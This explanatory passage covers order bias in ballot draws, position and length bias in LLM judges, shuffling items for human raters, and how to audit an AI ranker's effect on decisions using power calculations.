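Grant (2021), in *Uncovering Bias in Order Assignment*, tested whether candidate order was random in 41 statewide contests from 2018 and 2020 in Texas and West Virginia. Most Texas orders looked random, but not all did. Today@Sam reports that Beto O'Rourke, a popular candidate in the three-way 2018 Democratic primary for the US Senate, was listed first in 118 counties. Fair draws would have put him first in about 85, with a standard deviation of 7.5.

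A draw can depart from randomness by accident. In a four-way Democratic primary in 2020, Kelly Stone was listed first in 98 counties, second in 70, third in 54 and last in 32. Officials often draw wads of paper from a bowl, and the state party often draws for rural counties that have no local Democratic contests. Grant suggests that the party reused the same wads, so one that was easier to pick up would have kept coming out early. California's law guards against this by requiring capsules of uniform weight, size, shape and texture.

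West Virginia's ballots show why auditors should test the full order of names as well as each candidate's average position. In the 2020 Democratic primary for the US Senate, two of the three candidates were listed both first and last unusually often. Tests of the full order detected this pattern, but tests of averages missed it because each candidate's average position was almost exactly second. County clerks from both parties arrange the names, and Grant thinks they favoured different candidates. With only 55 counties, no single race was conclusive, but seven of the eleven partisan races had p-values below 0.20, when chance would produce about two.

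Grant found less evidence of bias in Texas in 2018 and 2020 than in 2014, possibly because a new law required counties to report their ballot orders for publication online. Publishing the orders costs little and lets anyone check the draws. But researchers later showed that the statistical test used in the 2014 analysis gives too many false positives, so some of the apparent improvement may come from better statistical methods.

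### Asking in both orders

When a person or model judges two answers, the equivalent of rotation is to ask in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops either answer from winning by position alone, but it can leave many pairs undecided. In prompts that put the article before the summaries, for example, swapping the summaries reversed over half of DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts. Researchers can show the two orders to different people, because someone who sees the same pair twice may remember their first verdict.

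If a judge gives probabilities, researchers can average them across both orders instead. This removes any overall advantage of appearing first or second, because each answer appears once in each place, but it requires twice as many judgments. When Lukassen and colleagues tried it with the typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. The gain was probably small because order mostly reverses close calls, which even an unbiased judge would often get wrong.

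Averaging also makes preferences look weaker than they are. In the earlier example, the judge's two figures for A, 90% and 50%, average 70%, but the content alone would give 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

This causes trouble when researchers combine many comparisons into a ranking. Suppose the judge prefers B to a third answer, C, by the same odds of 3 to 1. The standard model gives each answer one quality score, so the odds multiply and the judge should prefer A to C by 9 to 1. After averaging, the odds are 7 to 3 for A over B and for B over C. These multiply to about 5.4 to 1, but averaging the judge's probabilities for A and C gives 6 to 1. As Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL*, one set of scores generally can't fit such averages, so it is better to estimate the position effect and remove it before building the ranking.

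Researchers can sometimes do this even if they have shown each pair in only one order. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and A before C, and chooses the first answer with odds of 9, 9 and 27 to 1. Then

(9 × 9) / 27 = 3

The quality of the answers cancels out, leaving the factor by which being shown first multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen. Cai and colleagues prove that this works when the comparisons form a loop in which the effects of order don't cancel, so a single pair shown in one order is not enough. The method also assumes that position has the same effect on every pair, which may not hold if the judge relies on position more when the answers are otherwise hard to tell apart.

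### What more comparisons cannot reveal

Researchers can measure a position effect because the same answer can appear in either place. They cannot measure a judge's preference for long answers in the same way, because an answer keeps its length wherever it appears. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, analysed a model in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, after removing the effect of position, is

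(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

Here c is how strongly the judge prefers longer answers. Suppose A is one unit longer than B, and the formula must add up to 2. A could be better by 2 with no length bias (c = 0), or the answers could be equally good with a strong bias (c = 2). The verdicts would be the same either way. Adding more answers doesn't settle the question, because researchers can still lower c and raise the quality of every longer answer to match.

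Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help. Xu and colleagues increased the number 26-fold and gained no information about c. A statistical correction that uses only comparisons must therefore assume something, such as that length and quality are unrelated.

Correcting for length helps when length is unrelated to quality. In one test where this was true, judges had to find the five best answers out of 30. Five judges that favoured longer answers found 61% of the best ones on average, with or without swapping the order. Correcting for length raised this to 85%. But on a collection of real summaries in which longer ones tended to be better, a similar correction lowered the figure from 52% to 43%.

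One solution is to write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content, so that any preference must come from length. Another is to obtain some trusted verdicts and use the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With at least ten trusted verdicts, this check never approved a correction where length was a sign of quality, though the sample was too small to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. Forty verdicts from a stronger model cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the original evaluation by a cheap judge.

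### Scoring items alone and shuffling for each reader

Scoring each item separately avoids direct comparisons. If a developer gives a model each item in a fresh prompt, there is no order to influence it. People remember what they have just seen, so order can still affect their scores. In figure skating and music competitions, judges tend to give later performers higher marks, according to research that Grant cites. Separate scores can also hide small differences, since two good answers may get the same mark.

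Shuffling the items for each reader spreads any remaining effect of order evenly across them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate five AI responses to a task from their occupation. The order of the responses was fixed until February 2026 and random afterwards. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how often a response was good enough to use without edits, depending on how long the task would take a person. The slope is the change in the log odds of a response being good enough for each tenfold increase in that time.

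| Order of responses | Ratings | Ten-minute tasks | 1,000-minute tasks | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12,640 | 69% | 52% | −0.361 |
| Random | 48,205 | 67% | 56% | −0.243 |

The estimated fall in success on longer tasks was about a third less steep when the responses were in random order. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the tasks and participants could also have changed between the two periods. Mertens and colleagues adjusted the early ratings for average differences between positions, which moved the overall slope only from −0.269 to −0.263. If order had caused the whole gap and the adjustment had fully corrected for it, the slope should have moved to about −0.243. So most of the gap probably has another cause, or the adjustment missed part of the effect. Their main conclusion, that success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, holds either way. Shuffling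 the responses from the start would have avoided this uncertainty.

Shuffling works best when many people judge the same items. If only one reviewer sees a list, an item at the bottom may still go unread, and shuffling only ensures that chance determines which item that is.

### Keeping a useful ranking

The main drawback of shuffling is that readers with little time lose the help of a good ranking. In the example with 20 findings, shuffling cut the chance of reading a serious flaw at the top from 100% to 44%. Several compromises keep some of the benefit of a ranking.

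| Compromise | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only near-ties | A consistent advantage among items of similar merit | Control over which items count as near-ties | Small differences in merit no longer affect the order |
| Fix a sorting rule in advance | The freedom to choose a convenient order for each list | Control over the ratings or names used for sorting | The rule may suit some lists badly |
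| Require the reviewer to read every serious item | The risk that she stops before reaching one | Less careful reading towards the end, and control over what counts as serious | The reviewer's time |

Shuffling near-ties has the smallest downside. In the 20-finding example, three equally serious findings at the top would have a 100%, 90% and 81% chance of being read. Shuffling them gives each a chance of about 90%, and the reviewer still reads as many of the three on average. Compulsory reading protects serious findings better, but it can take a lot of time. Twelve findings that take ten minutes each require two hours, and if an AI marks everything as serious, the reviewer has to read the whole list.

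These compromises can be combined, but all of them depend on accurate ratings, so somebody has to check a random sample of the items the AI rates as minor. If one in 50 of the items rated minor is serious, checking 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Auditing a ranker

An auditor can measure how much a ranking affects decisions by shuffling some of the lists and comparing the outcomes with those from the rest. The auditor must choose these lists at random, and the reviewers should not know which ones they are. The auditor should also choose the outcome measure in advance, such as the share of programs approved or the share of planted flaws found.

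If reviewers decide differently with the AI's order than with a random one, the order affects their decisions. That doesn't show the ranker is biased, because a good ranking should also change what people decide. Planting known flaws in the material makes the result easier to interpret. If reviewers find fewer of those flaws with the AI's order, the ranking makes flaws harder to find, whether or not anyone intended that.

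Small effects require large audits. Suppose that 20% of decisions favour some option when the lists are shuffled, and p is the share when they are not. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (known as 80% power). The number of decisions needed in each group is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + p × (1 − p)] / (p − 0.20)²

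The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise to 23%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or about 2,900.

| Rise to detect | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 |
| 20% to 23% | 2,900 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 |

An audit with 500 decisions in each group would miss a rise from 20% to 23% about four times in five. Finding no difference in an audit of that size is therefore weak evidence that the order has no effect. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If the same few reviewers make many of them, the audit needs more decisions.

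Auditors may not want to shuffle half of all lists, because readers of shuffled lists lose the benefit of the ranking. If they shuffle only a tenth, detecting the same three-point rise takes about 1,600 shuffled lists and 14,100 ordinary ones. Fewer readers get a shuffled list than with an even split, but the audit needs nearly three times as many decisions in total.

Checking the orders themselves can take far fewer cases. Grant needed only 254 county orders, and no votes, to detect O'Rourke's advantage. Similarly, an auditor could check how often a shopping site puts its own product first among equally good ones. This can show a consistent preference, but not whether that preference changes what people buy.

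An auditor can also detect a bias with fewer lists by deciding in advance which items a ranker has reason to favour. In Texas's 2020 Republican presidential primary, which had seven candidates, Grant's general tests for any departure from randomness gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.14, whereas tests of whether counties had favoured the incumbent, Donald Trump, gave p-values that rounded to zero.
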